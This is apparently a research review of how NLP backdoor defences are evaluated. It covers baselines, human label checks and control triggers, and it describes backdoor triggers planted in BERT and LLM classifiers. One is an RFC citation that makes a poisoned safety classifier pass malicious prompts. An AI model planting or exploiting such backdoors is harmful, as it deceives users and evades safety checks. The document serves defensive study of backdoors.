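The opposite failure occurs on HSOL. CUBE does well against three of the four triggers, but with BadNet the ASR is 100% after the defence, compared with 99.84% before it and 7.81% for the oracle, so CUBE removed none of the backdoor. The clean accuracy of 95.13% doesn't reveal this, since it is within a point of the undefended model's.

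The paper doesn't explain this result. The most natural guess is that the poisoned texts fell in the same cluster as the clean texts with the target label, so the rule kept them all. If the poisoned texts had formed the largest cluster on their own, CUBE would have discarded the clean texts under that label, and accuracy should have dropped. The nonsense word is the simplest of the four triggers, and CUBE handles it well on the other two datasets, so success on one dataset is weak evidence that CUBE will work on another.

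### The disagreement over style triggers

*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* reports a baseline ASR of 79.98% for Bible-style sentences on SST-2. OpenBackdoor's oracle model, also a BERT tested on Bible style, has an ASR of 29.02%. Judged by the first baseline, the style attack would seem to be barely a backdoor, whereas the second leaves 48 points for a defence to remove.

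The two papers agree fairly well on everything else. These are their figures for BERT models trained without poison, in per cent:

| Trigger and dataset | Shen and colleagues' clean-trained model | OpenBackdoor's oracle model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word, SST-2 | 8.92 | 12.28 |
| Syntax, SST-2 | 25.46 | 32.46 |
| Syntax, AG's News | 6.02 | 4.96 |
| Bible style, SST-2 | 79.98 | 29.02 |
| Bible style, AG's News | 83.27 | 5.01 |

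A general difference in how the two groups trained BERT or computed the ASR should also have shown up in the first three rows. The cause is therefore probably specific to the style experiments, and there are three obvious candidates.

One is the denominator, the set of texts over which the ASR is calculated. This can be inferred from OpenBackdoor's percentages. For the inserted and syntactic triggers on SST-2, nearly every figure corresponds to a whole number of sentences out of 912, the number of negative sentences in the standard test set. The style figures after defence fit 896. Both are about half of the 1,821 test sentences, as expected if "positive" is the target label and the ASR excludes sentences that were originally positive. The style baselines from Shen and colleagues fit neither 912 nor, in most cases, 1,821. They may be averages over several runs or come from a test set of a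 different size.

Even so, the denominator cannot explain the gap. If Shen and colleagues did keep the positive sentences in, a model that called all of them positive, along with 29% of the negative ones, would produce a result of about 65%. On AG's News, where a quarter of the stories already have the target label, the same calculation gives less than 30%.

A different target label might also explain the gap, since biblical phrasing may push a classifier towards one label. Shen and colleagues say they kept the original settings, which would make "positive" the target in both papers, but the mixed labels on their sample sentences leave some doubt. But a different target would not easily explain the gap on AG's News.

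The remaining possibility is that the rewritten sentences differ between the two papers. Neither paper reports the settings of the style-transfer program in enough detail to compare them. A much cruder set of rewrites could raise the baseline, as could a fault in how one group prepared its data or its reference model. The papers don't contain enough information to establish the cause. OpenBackdoor is open source, so someone with both sets of rewrites could settle much of the question by running them through the same clean-trained BERT.

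Until then the lower figure looks more believable, mainly because three deliberately backdoored models score below the 79.98% that Shen and colleagues report for a model with no backdoor. On SST-2, OpenBackdoor's undefended BERT, backdoored with Bible-style sentences, gives the target label to 77.30% of such sentences. For the same attack, *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.11% and *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports 54.72%. If a clean model normally gave the target label to four in five such sentences, backdoored models should not keep scoring lower. The three results are not fully independent, because Jiang and colleagues generated their style sentences with OpenBackdoor.

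### Whether newer defences report a reference

By 2025 researchers had known about this problem for three years. Checking a few named recent papers gives some idea of whether practice has changed, but it is not a survey of the field.

Zhang and colleagues use a large language model to generate rewrites that make the victim model output the target label, then retrain the victim on such rewrites paired with the labels from the training set. Jiang and colleagues look for words whose embeddings move unusually far during training and replace the affected values with those of an empty padding token. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, work on attention heads, the components that determine how much weight the model gives each word when processing another. They find heads that behave suspiciously alike when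 a trigger is present and train them to behave more like the rest.

None of the three papers includes a clean-trained or oracle model in its main results. Each reports clean accuracy and ASR with and without the defence. *DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, also names clean accuracy and ASR as its measures of how well a model has been purified.

A defence can reasonably do without a clean model, but that doesn't justify leaving one out of the evaluation. Hu and colleagues assume a user who has downloaded a finished model and cannot see its training data, so the user could never train an oracle. Jin and colleagues count the need for an extra clean model as a drawback of earlier defences. But the researchers who planted the backdoor could train an oracle with one more run for each attack and dataset.

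OpenBackdoor's oracle figures can serve as a rough substitute. This table sets them beside some of the published results for BERT, in per cent:

| Defence | Trigger and dataset | ASR after defence | OpenBackdoor oracle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadLLM-TG | Syntax, HSOL | 29.14 | 7.72 | +21.42 |
| BadLLM-TG | Syntax, SST-2 | 14.36 | 32.46 | −18.10 |
| Backdoor Token Unlearning | Syntax, SST-2 | 24.36 | 32.46 | −8.10 |
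| Backdoor Token Unlearning | Syntax, AG's News | 37.39 | 4.96 | +32.43 |
| Attention-head alignment | Rare word, SST-2 | 11.23 | 12.28 | −1.05 |
| Attention-head alignment | Rare word, AG's News | 9.87 | 0.89 | +8.98 |

The defence's highest ASR in its twelve tests is the 29.14% for BadLLM-TG on HSOL. This suggests that a good part of the backdoor is still in place, although the same ASR would be unremarkable on SST-2, where an oracle model scores 32.46% with the syntactic trigger. The 7.72% reference for HSOL is only approximate. Undefended models are about 90% accurate in Zhang and colleagues' HSOL tests and about 95% accurate in OpenBackdoor's, so the true floor in Zhang and colleagues' set-up may be somewhat higher. It is unlikely to be anywhere near 29%, however, because another defence in the same test, MuScleLoRA, has an ASR of 0.80% with almost the same clean accuracy, so a working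 classifier can evidently give these texts their original label.

In the attention-head results, two similar ASRs also mean different things. The 11.23% on SST-2 is about what a model with no backdoor would score, while the 9.87% on AG's News is roughly nine points above what such a model would score there. Jin and colleagues define ASR loosely, as accuracy on the poisoned test set, and don't mention excluding texts that already had the target label. The SST-2 figures imply that they did, since a repaired model would otherwise score around 50%.

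Results far below the oracle need as much explanation as results above it. After BadLLM-TG, the ASR for syntax on SST-2 is only 14.36%, but clean accuracy has dropped from 90.55% to 70.26%. If the model errs about as often on ordinary non-target sentences as on triggered ones, it must misclassify around 45% of the sentences whose correct label is the target label. Such a model would have learned to avoid that label, and its low ASR would be weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. Zhang and colleagues report that the defence keeps 96.3% of the original accuracy on average, which obscures the much larger loss in this case.

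Their average ASR also obscures this, because it combines tests well above the floor with others well below it. The average over the twelve tests is 14.29%, while OpenBackdoor's oracle figures for the same triggers and datasets average 10.65%. From these averages alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the defence comes within four points of a perfect repair.

Backdoor Token Unlearning has a very low ASR on SST-2 without any such loss of accuracy. The ASR is 5.50% for the inserted sentence and 6.79% for the Bible style, both below the 9 to 10% of ordinary sentences that the same models get wrong. The defended models may make most of their mistakes on positive sentences and few on negative ones, which would lower the ASR with or without a trigger. Checking this would require the clean accuracy for each class, but the paper gives only the total.

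Jiang and colleagues also test their defence on other architectures, for which they have not even a rough substitute baseline. With the inserted sentence on SST-2, the ASR after the defence is 5.17% for LLaMA2-7B and 25.78% for GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure could reflect a surviving backdoor or a weaker model's normal response to an irrelevant sentence about a 3D movie, and a baseline measured on BERT is not enough to tell which.

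Reference figures borrowed from another paper are risky even when the architecture, dataset and trigger all match. Jiang and colleagues reran CUBE on SST-2 with BERT and 10% poisoning, and got an ASR of 28.18% for the syntactic trigger, where Cui and colleagues had reported 45.61%. Against the same oracle figure of 32.46%, CUBE leaves 13 points of the attack in place by Cui and colleagues' figure and none by Jiang and colleagues'. The two largest differences in the table, 21 and 32 points, are harder to attribute to a change of laboratory. For smaller differences, a paper needs its own oracle or clean-trained model, tested on the same triggered sentences as the defended model.

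## Checking whether triggered sentences keep their correct label

Oracle and clean-trained models cannot separate triggered sentences that have lost their meaning from those that only confuse the classifier. Someone has to read the sentences or find a measurement that can replace reading. Researchers have tried both reading and similarity scores, which take less effort but are a poor substitute.

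### How similarity scores work

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, with similar embeddings for texts of related meaning. Two common ones are the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT adapted for comparing sentences. To score a triggered text, researchers encode the original as u and the triggered version as v, then take the cosine of the angle between them:

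> similarity = Σ uᵢvᵢ / ( √Σ uᵢ² × √Σ vᵢ² )

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Cui and colleagues use this score in OpenBackdoor to check validity, meaning whether a triggered text still means what the original meant. They compute it with USE. These are the averages, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match:

| Trigger | SST-2 | HSOL | AG's News |
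|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 92.97 | 97.03 | 98.95 |
| AddSent | 83.78 | 80.18 | 91.57 |
| SynBkd | 66.49 | 40.22 | 44.73 |
| StyleBkd | 59.42 | 66.02 | 65.85 |

Sentences with inserted triggers score high on similarity because most of the original text is unchanged, while rewritten sentences score much lower. But the scores don't match how often the label changes, which is the damage that matters for a classifier. Syntactic rewrites have the highest similarity on SST-2, yet the oracle models gave the target label to 32.46% of them there, compared with 7.72% on HSOL and 4.96% on AG's News, where similarity is lowest.

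An example in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) suggests why. One of the paper's syntactic rewrites of a news story begins "when friday friday was mr. greenspan, mr. greenspan said friday". This is nonsense, but a reader can still guess that the story is about the economy, so its topic label is still correct.

Scores from different papers are not comparable either. You et al. also have a column headed "USE", but according to a footnote, its scores come from a different encoder, a small RoBERTa-style model trained on paraphrases.

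### Why similar sentences can have different labels

In the film review about dragons, "well-shot but badly written", changing "badly" to "beautifully" replaces one word out of more than a dozen but turns criticism into praise. Adding "not" to "the ending is convincing" turns praise into criticism. In both cases the two versions share their subject and almost all their words, so an encoder that measures general relatedness will tend to place them close together.

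A rewrite can also keep the correct label but have low similarity to the original. You et al. had a language model rewrite "it all feels like a monty python sketch gone horribly wrong" in the voice of a sports commentator, and it produced "It's like a sports match that's gone off the rails!" Losing the Monty Python reference should lower the similarity, but the verdict on the film is the same.

Some attacks use a similarity threshold to keep the label correct. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) describes an attack that inserts or substitutes many ordinary words, such as "also" and "perhaps", until those words become associated with the target label. The program discards any change that brings the cosine similarity below 0.9. When people checked 60 of the triggered test sentences, only 78% had kept their label.

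The threshold applies to one change at a time, so several small changes may add up to a large one. In one published example, "thoroughly unpleasant experience" becomes "deeply emotionally charged film". Gupta and colleagues count the sentiment as preserved, which the word "trashy" earlier in the sentence supports, but the rewording removes the clearest negative judgement.

### A backdoor that seemed to survive retraining

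Cui and colleagues use similarity to interpret an experiment on whether backdoors survive further training. They planted backdoors in BERT with six attacks on SST-2, then fine-tuned each model on IMDB, a larger set of film reviews, with no poisoned examples. They call this second stage clean-tuning. After it, the models were tested on triggered IMDB reviews:

| Attack | Trigger | Similarity | ASR on SST-2 before | ASR on IMDB after |
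|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | rare word | 93.21 | 100 | 16.81 |
| EP | rare word | 92.26 | 100 | 20.18 |
| LWP | combination of rare words | 89.29 | 90.06 | 61.02 |
| SOS | sentence with chosen words | 71.90 | 100 | 10.54 |
| LWS | learned synonym swaps | 50.00 | 100 | 77.08 |
| TrojanLM | machine-written sentence | 7.10 | 97.26 | 92.72 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that training on a larger dataset erases the backdoor for most attacks. LWS and TrojanLM have the highest ASRs after clean-tuning and the lowest similarity, and Cui and colleagues suggest that these two attacks may drastically change the original meaning. If so, clean-tuning could have removed their backdoors too, and the high ASRs would come from reviews whose meaning had changed.

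To test this, the experiment would need an unpoisoned BERT trained in the same two stages, on clean SST-2 and then clean IMDB, to classify the same triggered reviews. LWS learns its synonym swaps during the attack, so this control model would have to classify the texts made for the poisoned model. Human labels for the triggered reviews would then show whether the swaps changed the reviews' meaning or only caused the model to misclassify them.

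The damage explanation is more plausible for LWS than for TrojanLM. In the OpenBackdoor example, LWS turns "well-shot but badly written" into "fully - bombed but v written", so the swaps change the words that carry the opinion. TrojanLM leaves the dragon review intact and adds a sentence about a girl from Seattle and her boyfriend. IMDB reviews average 232 words, so adding one sentence to each is unlikely to turn nine in ten negative reviews into positive ones unless the added sentences express praise.

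Cui and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, poisoning on IMDB and clean-tuning on SST-2, and TrojanLM's ASR was 70.07%. Changed meaning and confusion together therefore probably account for no more than 70 points on sentences of about 19 words. The same kind of insertion should do less harm to a review twelve times as long, so a good part of the 92.72% was probably a real backdoor.

TrojanLM's similarity of 7.10 on SST-2 is hard to believe. SOS also adds a sentence but scores 71.90, and TrojanLM scores 74.29 on HSOL, the toxicity dataset. The 7.10 could be a misprint or a calculation error. LWS's score also varies sharply between the datasets, from 50.00 on SST-2 to 97.07 on HSOL.

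On the toxicity data, the link between low similarity and survival disappears. When models were poisoned on HSOL and then clean-tuned on OffensEval, a set of offensive posts about twice as large, five of the six attacks kept an ASR above 97%, whether their similarity was 74 or 97. The sixth, LWP, fell to 72.38%.

LWP does not fit the pattern on film reviews either, since it has high similarity and an ASR of 61.02%. Its backdoor may have survived because the attack trains it into every layer of the network. But the LWP model was only 85.58% accurate on ordinary IMDB reviews, while the other five reached at least 92%, and a weaker model may also make more mistakes on triggered reviews.

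### Human labels for triggered sentences

Three studies asked people to label triggered SST-2 sentences, and they asked somewhat different questions.

Gupta and colleagues compared people's labels for 60 triggered test sentences per attack with the labels of the original sentences. The share that kept its label was 80% for Bible style, 78% for BITE and 62% for the syntactic trigger. Bible style and BITE differ by only one sentence, which is too little to rank them. The syntactic trigger's share is clearly lower, though with 60 sentences its margin of error is about 12 points either way. In describing this check, Gupta and colleagues don't report how many annotators there were or how often they agreed.

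In a separate test, three crowd workers rated how well 30 triggered sentences kept the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 3. BITE scored highest at 2.21, followed by Bible style at 2.11 and syntax at 1.84. Both the human ratings and the encoder-based scores indicate that rewriting loses meaning, but they rank the rewrites differently. Syntax has a higher USE score than style on SST-2, but human raters put style above syntax for both meaning and label.

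These figures roughly indicate how much of the baseline ASR comes from sentences that no longer fit their label. Gupta and colleagues' test sentences were all originally negative, so about 38% of the syntactic rewrites no longer read as negative. If a classifier labels half of those positive and misclassifies the rest at its usual 9% rate, its ASR will be about 25%. Shen and colleagues measured 25.46%, and OpenBackdoor's oracle had an ASR of 32.46%. Changed meaning could therefore explain most of the syntactic baseline, although the three studies may not have used the same rewrites.

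The same calculation is further evidence against the 80% baseline that Shen and colleagues reported for Bible style. If all of the 20% of sentences that lost their label became positive, with ordinary errors on the rest, the ASR would be about 27%, close to the oracle's 29.02%.

You and colleagues ran the most informative of the three studies. Five graduate students, all native English speakers with no connection to the project, labelled the same 600 sentences, half of them positive and half negative. The sentences came in six sets of 100. One set was untouched, three came from the standard syntactic and style attacks, and two came from LLMBkd, an attack in which GPT-3.5 writes the triggered text. The majority vote decided each label:

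| Sentences | Kept label | Unclear | Tie | At least 4 of 5 chose the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 97 | 1 | 2 | 89 |
| Syntax | 80 | 8 | 2 | 66 |
| Bible style | 78 | 12 | 5 | 56 |
| Tweet style | 89 | 6 | 2 | 81 |
| GPT-3.5, Bible style | 98 | 0 | 2 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5, tweet style | 100 | 0 | 0 | 98 |

Bible style rarely reversed the sentiment. Most of the 22 sentences that lost their label became unclear or split the vote, and only about five or six got the opposite label (the published counts for this row don't quite add up). Syntax produced ten reversals. An annotation form that offers only "positive" and "negative" would hide this difference, since annotators would have to guess on every unclear sentence.

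The agreement column also shows damage that doesn't appear in the majority vote. At least four of the five students chose the original label for only 56 Bible-style sentences, compared with 89 untouched ones. Many of the sentences that kept their label by majority vote were harder for people to classify too.

GPT-3.5 did so well partly because the prompt specified which sentiment to write. For a negative test sentence, it instructed the model to rewrite the text so that its sentiment "becomes negative". The result shows that a language model can write text with a requested label, but not that its rewrites preserve the original meaning. These rewrites may also be easier to classify than the originals, which would lower the baseline ASR.

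Before hiring the students, You and colleagues had tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They accepted only workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%, and collected seven votes per sentence. The majority vote matched the original label on 103 of 199 untouched sentences, barely better than chance, and on 98 of 200 Bible-style sentences. Without the untouched set, a researcher could have concluded from the second figure that style transfer destroys half the labels.

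*KALLIMA* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2022) reports a "label consistency rate", which is a different measure despite looking similar. Its method strengthens clean-label attacks by altering the texts to make them hard for a model to classify, then adding the trigger. For each of four triggers, five people labelled 60 shuffled sentences, giving 300 annotations per trigger. Each set contained 20 sentences from the new method, 20 from an ordinary clean-label attack and 20 from a dirty-label attack.

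The rate compares those human labels with the label that the attacker assigned in training. The dirty-label texts scored much lower because a review that stays negative after the trigger is added counts as inconsistent if its training label is "positive". So the rate measures how suspicious poisoned training data would look to an inspector. Judging an ASR requires a different measure, the share of test texts that kept their original label.

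In one comparison that is still useful, the new method's texts were about as consistent as those from the ordinary clean-label attack. Chen and colleagues infer from this that the trigger causes most of the labelling errors. But each group had only 20 sentences, so one sentence shifts the rate by five points, and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Language models as judges

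A language model could label far more sentences than five students, but none of these three studies compared a model's labels with its annotators' labels. Newer attacks use language models to write the triggers. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) instruct a model to rewrite text without changing its meaning, then assess the results by perplexity and by how often detectors flag them.

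Anyone who wants to use a model as a judge should therefore measure its agreement with people first. Raw agreement can mislead when one label dominates. If people call 80 of 100 triggered sentences negative, a judge that answers "negative" every time agrees with them 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the judge that always answers "negative", pₒ and pₑ are both 0.8, so κ is 0.

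The check has to include triggered text, because a judge model that labels ordinary film reviews very well may still label biblical phrasing as praise, just as a classifier might. It also helps to report the two kinds of disagreement separately, since accepting sentences that people find unclear or reversed leaves semantic damage in the test set, while rejecting sentences that people find clearly negative removes the difficult cases. Using the same model to write and judge the rewrites seems unwise, since it may give a sentence its intended label even when the wording doesn't convey that meaning.

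### Building a label-verified set

A label-verified set contains only triggered texts whose correct label people have confirmed after the trigger was added. The studies above suggest a fairly simple procedure:

1. Add the trigger to test texts that don't have the target label, and fix this set before any model classifies it.
2. Mix in untouched texts from every class and some triggered texts that do have the target label. If every biblical sentence were negative, annotators could learn to label the style instead of the content.
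3. Show at least three annotators the text alone, without its original version, its original label or any model's prediction.
4. Let them choose "unclear" as well as the labels. Decide in advance how to treat ties.
5. Keep a triggered text if the majority gives it its original label.
6. Report how many texts the check excluded, and whether they were unclear, tied or relabelled, along with the agreement between annotators and their accuracy on the untouched texts.

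This would keep 78 of 100 Bible-style sentences from You and colleagues. A real test set would use only sentences from the non-target half, where the share kept could be higher or lower.

Having people read every sentence can be affordable. The students in that study each received a $25 gift card for labelling 600 sentences, which took about an hour. At that rate, three people could each label all 912 negative SST-2 test sentences in one trigger style for a total of about $115, plus the cost of the extra texts. For long reviews or large test sets, a random sample is enough, as long as the paper gives the margin of error.

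Every model should then classify both the full set and the verified set. The verified set should contain almost no changed labels, so the baseline that remains on it comes from distribution shift and ordinary mistakes. Accuracy on untouched text gives an estimate of the ordinary mistakes, and the rest is distribution shift.

Results on the full set are still necessary because the exclusions are not random. The sentences that a paraphrasing program distorts most may also carry the trigger most strongly, so removing them could make a surviving backdoor look smaller. If the excess ASR is high on the full set but low on the verified one, the surviving backdoor may respond mainly to the distorted sentences, and the exclusions should be checked again. Repeating the calculation with the unclear sentences included is also useful because it shows how much the result depends on them.

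### What goes wrong when a classifier picks the sentences

Using a clean-trained classifier instead of annotators, and keeping only the triggered sentences it still labels correctly, selects for sentences that are easy for that particular classifier. A hateful comment in verse that people recognise at once will be thrown out if the verse makes the classifier mislabel it, even though its correct label never changed.

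The selection also distorts the baseline. Suppose two clean-trained models each give the target label to 25 of 100 triggered sentences, with 15 sentences in common. A researcher filters with the first model, keeping the 75 sentences it got right. On these, the first model's ASR is zero by construction, while the second gives the target label to ten of them, or 13.3%. If the first model is also the reference, the second appears to have an excess ASR of 13.3 points, although neither has a backdoor. A perfectly repaired model could fail the test in the same way.

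Using the defended model as the filter is worse, because its ASR is then zero no matter how much of the backdoor remains. Statistics based on how a model learns, such as the Area Under the Margin, carry a similar risk, because a sentence that is hard for the model can score like one whose label has changed.

If a classifier has to do the filtering, the baseline should come from other clean-trained models that were not used to filter. In the example, a fresh model would also score about 13.3%, and the false excess would disappear. The set would still contain too few difficult sentences, so it would be a poor test of how the defended model handles unusual text that has kept its meaning.

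## Control triggers: inserted sentences and fragments of triggers

Cui and colleagues point out that an inserted sentence such as "I love this movie" can influence the predictions of even a clean-trained model. The AddSent trigger, "I watch this 3D movie", expresses almost no opinion, and its oracle ASR on SST-2 is only about three points higher than that of a nonsense word, which could be chance.

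The sentiment of a trigger sentence can also oppose the target label. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the trigger sentence is "He is a strong actor" and the target label is negative. Praise should push a clean-trained model away from that label, so a high ASR is harder to attribute to the wording.

Comparison with a clean-trained model doesn't show whether a defended model reacts to the trigger in particular or to inserted text in general. To find out, researchers need a control trigger, an insertion or rewrite of the same kind that the attacker never used. Both models classify the same texts with the trigger and again with the control, which gives four rates:

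> trigger-specific excess = (defended − clean-trained, on the trigger) − (defended − clean-trained, on the control)

Suppose the defended model gives the target label to 40% of texts with the trigger and 35% with the control, and the clean-trained model gives it to 10% of both. The excess ASR is 30 points, but only 5 of them are specific to the trigger. The other 25 could come from a backdoor that responds to many insertions or from a defence that made the model fragile. Applying the same defence to an unpoisoned model would help separate the two, because that model has no backdoor.

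### Matching the control to the trigger

For a rare word such as "cf", the control is another meaningless token of similar rarity, inserted in the same place. If the defended model reacts only to "cf", the backdoor has survived. If it reacts to both tokens and the clean-trained model reacts to neither, the defended model may have learned to associate any out-of-place token with the target label.

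OpenBackdoor lists "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq" as triggers for its BadNet attack, so none of them can be a control for the others. But in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted only one such word per model, which would make "mn" a fair control for the "cf" model. They also noticed that tokenization splits some offensive words into fragments that include a trigger token, so a control shouldn't share fragments with the trigger either.

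An inserted sentence needs a control of the same length, position and sentiment. Position can greatly affect the attack success rate (ASR). Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, poisoned the language model FLAN-T5-small by adding "tell me seriously" to the end of positive SST-2 sentences. The ASR was 99.23% when the phrase was at the end of the test sentences and 35.20% when it was at a random position. A control sentence in a different position from the trigger could therefore seem harmless only because of its position.

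For sentiment, *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) screens trigger words in a way that would also suit controls. It excludes negations, quantities, names and opinion words, and accepts a candidate only if it scores at least 0.8 on each of four checks, including whether the expected answer stays the same. If a control that passes such a screen still gets a high response, this suggests that the model reacts to any extra sentence. If the clean-trained model does the same, the sentence is probably diluting short texts. A high response to the trigger but a low one to the control suggests that the model is reacting to the attacker's sentence in particular.

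For a syntactic trigger, the same paraphrasing network should rewrite the texts to fit another template, preferably one that doesn't also open with a subordinate clause. A high response would suggest that the model responds to the network's output in general, with its repeated words and lost details, while a low one would suggest that the template matters. For a style trigger, the control is another style from the same rewriting program, such as poetry for a Bible-style backdoor. A high response would point to traces the program leaves in every style, and a low one to the Bible style itself.

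These rewritten controls are hard to match to the trigger. The attacker picks an unusually distinctive template or style, so any other is likely to change the sentence less. Styles also differ in how much they damage meaning. In You and colleagues' study, more sentences kept their label in tweet style than in Bible style. A model with no backdoor could therefore score higher on the trigger than on the control. Subtracting the clean-trained model's rates removes part of this difference. Using only source sentences for which annotators confirmed the label of both rewrites also helps.

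### Fragments and the false triggered rate

Yang and colleagues studied fragments because ordinary users might write them. Their trigger sentence for IMDB film reviews was "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Few reviewers would write that whole sentence, but many might write "I have watched this movie last weekend". If the shorter sentence sets off the backdoor, honest users will get wrong results and may expose the attack.

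Their false triggered rate (FTR) measures this. For a fragment S, it is calculated in the same way as the ASR, with S in place of the trigger:

> FTR(S) = (non-target texts that get the target label with S inserted) / (all non-target texts)

A trigger's FTR is the average FTR of those fragments that people might plausibly write. Yang and colleagues insert each fragment into every non-target text instead of searching for texts that already contain it. Such texts may be too few for a reliable rate, and different fragments would occur in different reviews, making their rates hard to compare.

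The table gives the IMDB results for BERT in per cent. The SOS column is for another attack by Yang and colleagues, which Cui and colleagues later used in their clean-tuning experiment.

| Inserted text | Clean-trained | Sentence attack | SOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger | 6.21 | 95.97 | 95.66 |
| I have watched this movie with my friends | 6.90 | 94.41 | 10.60 |
| I have watched this movie last weekend | 6.70 | 92.65 | 6.31 |
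| My friends have watched this movie last weekend | not reported | 80.31 | 9.29 |
| I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | 5.77 | 39.59 | 7.44 |
| My friends have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | not reported | 12.31 | 8.10 |

The clean-trained model hardly reacts to any of these sentences, so the high rates in the third column come from the poisoning. Yang and colleagues examined the models' attention scores to explain these rates. In the backdoored model, the scores concentrated on the trigger sentence, and a fragment still received a large share. They suggest that the backdoor may activate once enough trigger words appear. But the longest fragment in the table has the lowest rate, so which words remain, and in what order, must matter too.

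The average for the sentence attack is 63.85% on IMDB and between 55.23% and 99.23% on four other datasets. These averages depend on which fragments are chosen. With only three, the IMDB average would be 75.55%. On Amazon reviews, the rates for individual fragments range from 6.77% to 99.89%, so the rate for each fragment is more useful than the average.

SOS was designed to lower the FTR. Its trigger is three words, "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" in the IMDB version. The poisoned texts contain all three and carry the target label. Yang and colleagues also add negative examples, which contain only two of the words and keep their correct labels, so the model learns that two words are not enough to activate the backdoor. These examples have to come from both classes, because otherwise the two words could become a trigger for the only label they appeared with.

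With SOS, the average FTR falls to between 4.11% and 10.27% on the five datasets, while the ASR stays above 95%. The test favours SOS because none of the fragments contains all three trigger words, but it shows that a strong backdoor can have a low response to parts of its trigger. A low response to fragments after a defence is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

### Why a control must not overlap with the trigger

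Using one of these trigger fragments as a control would hide the backdoor. The sentence-attack model scores 89.76 points above the clean-trained model on the full trigger and 87.51 points above it on the fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends". Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves a trigger-specific excess of only 2.25 points, even though the backdoor is nearly perfect.

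A completely reworded trigger sentence can fail as a control in the same way. Yang and colleagues tried three other sentences about going to the cinema with friends at the weekend, and the SOS model gave the target label to more than 95% of reviews containing each one. All of these sentences contain the three trigger words, so they are unsuitable as controls even though they might look well matched.

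Replacing a trigger word with a synonym is no safer. When Raghuram and colleagues replaced "seriously" in "tell me seriously", the ASR on SST-2 was 97.48% with "earnestly", 90.68% with "sincerely" and 16.34% with "solemnly". All three are close in meaning to the original, and it would have been hard to predict which would activate the backdoor.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes a backdoor in a classifier that separates malicious prompts from harmless ones. The trigger was a citation of an internet standard, known as an RFC. A poisoned version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, passed 96% of malicious prompts as harmless when they cited any RFC, but only 17% when they cited documents from other bodies in the same format. It had mainly learned the token "RFC", although 17% is somewhat above the roughly 8% of malicious prompts that such a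 model missed with no citation.

A poisoned Llama model had learned a different part of the same trigger, its first word, "per". Prefixes beginning with "per" had an average ASR of 90%, compared with 5% for other prefixes. A random phrase meant as a control also began with "per", and it triggered the backdoor. Controls should therefore avoid even the most ordinary words in a trigger.

Fragments and synonyms are still worth testing if the results are reported separately from the controls. If a defended model reacts to them and a clean-trained model doesn't, part of the backdoor has probably survived, even if the exact trigger no longer works. In one test, Yang and colleagues took a model poisoned on Yelp reviews and trained it further on clean film reviews. Afterwards, the full trigger still had an ASR of 96.01%, and the fragments averaged 71.67%.

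### Comparing the true trigger with other words

Raghuram and colleagues compared a true trigger with other candidates as part of a defence. They planted the trigger "Seriously" in 5% of the positive SST-2 training sentences without changing any labels. The defence then ranks every word w in the training data by how much more common it is in the suspected target class than in the other class:

> score(w) = log [ P(w in the target class) / P(w in the other class) ]

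It inserts the ten highest-scoring words, one at a time, into the negative training sentences and records how often the backdoored model answers "positive". These are six of the ten:

| Word | Count in positive sentences | Count in negative sentences | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| seriously | 185 | 11 | 90.91 |
| powerful | 36 | 0 | 54.19 |
| terrific | 26 | 2 | 46.98 |
| hilarious | 24 | 3 | 46.16 |
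| remarkable | 24 | 2 | 6.04 |
| portrait | 35 | 2 | 1.27 |

The trigger stands out, as the defence needs it to, but most of the other words are praise, so they are poor controls for a neutral word. An unpoisoned model might also react to "powerful", either because of its meaning or because of a dataset shortcut, an association that happens to hold in the training data. Raghuram and colleagues report an unpoisoned model's response to the trigger but not to the nine other candidates. Those words need to be tested on an unpoisoned model too, because uneven counts don't always produce a response ("portrait" is an example).

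In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a better-matched control. They poisoned three language models for sentiment and toxicity classification, using pairs of names such as "James Bond" as triggers, and tested "Tom Jerry", which never appeared in the poisoned data. The true triggers had attack success rates of 88 to 99%, while the control stayed between 18 and 22%. In a model poisoned only with "James Bond", the single words "James" and "Bond" had rates of 42.73% and 40.76%, about twice as high as the control.

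Sivapiromrat and colleagues treat the control's 20% as the ordinary error rate. Their comparison doesn't include a clean-trained model, so some of that 20% could also come from the model responding weakly to any pair of names. This uncertainty matters little when the ASR is 90%, but it would matter if a defence had left an ASR of 30%.

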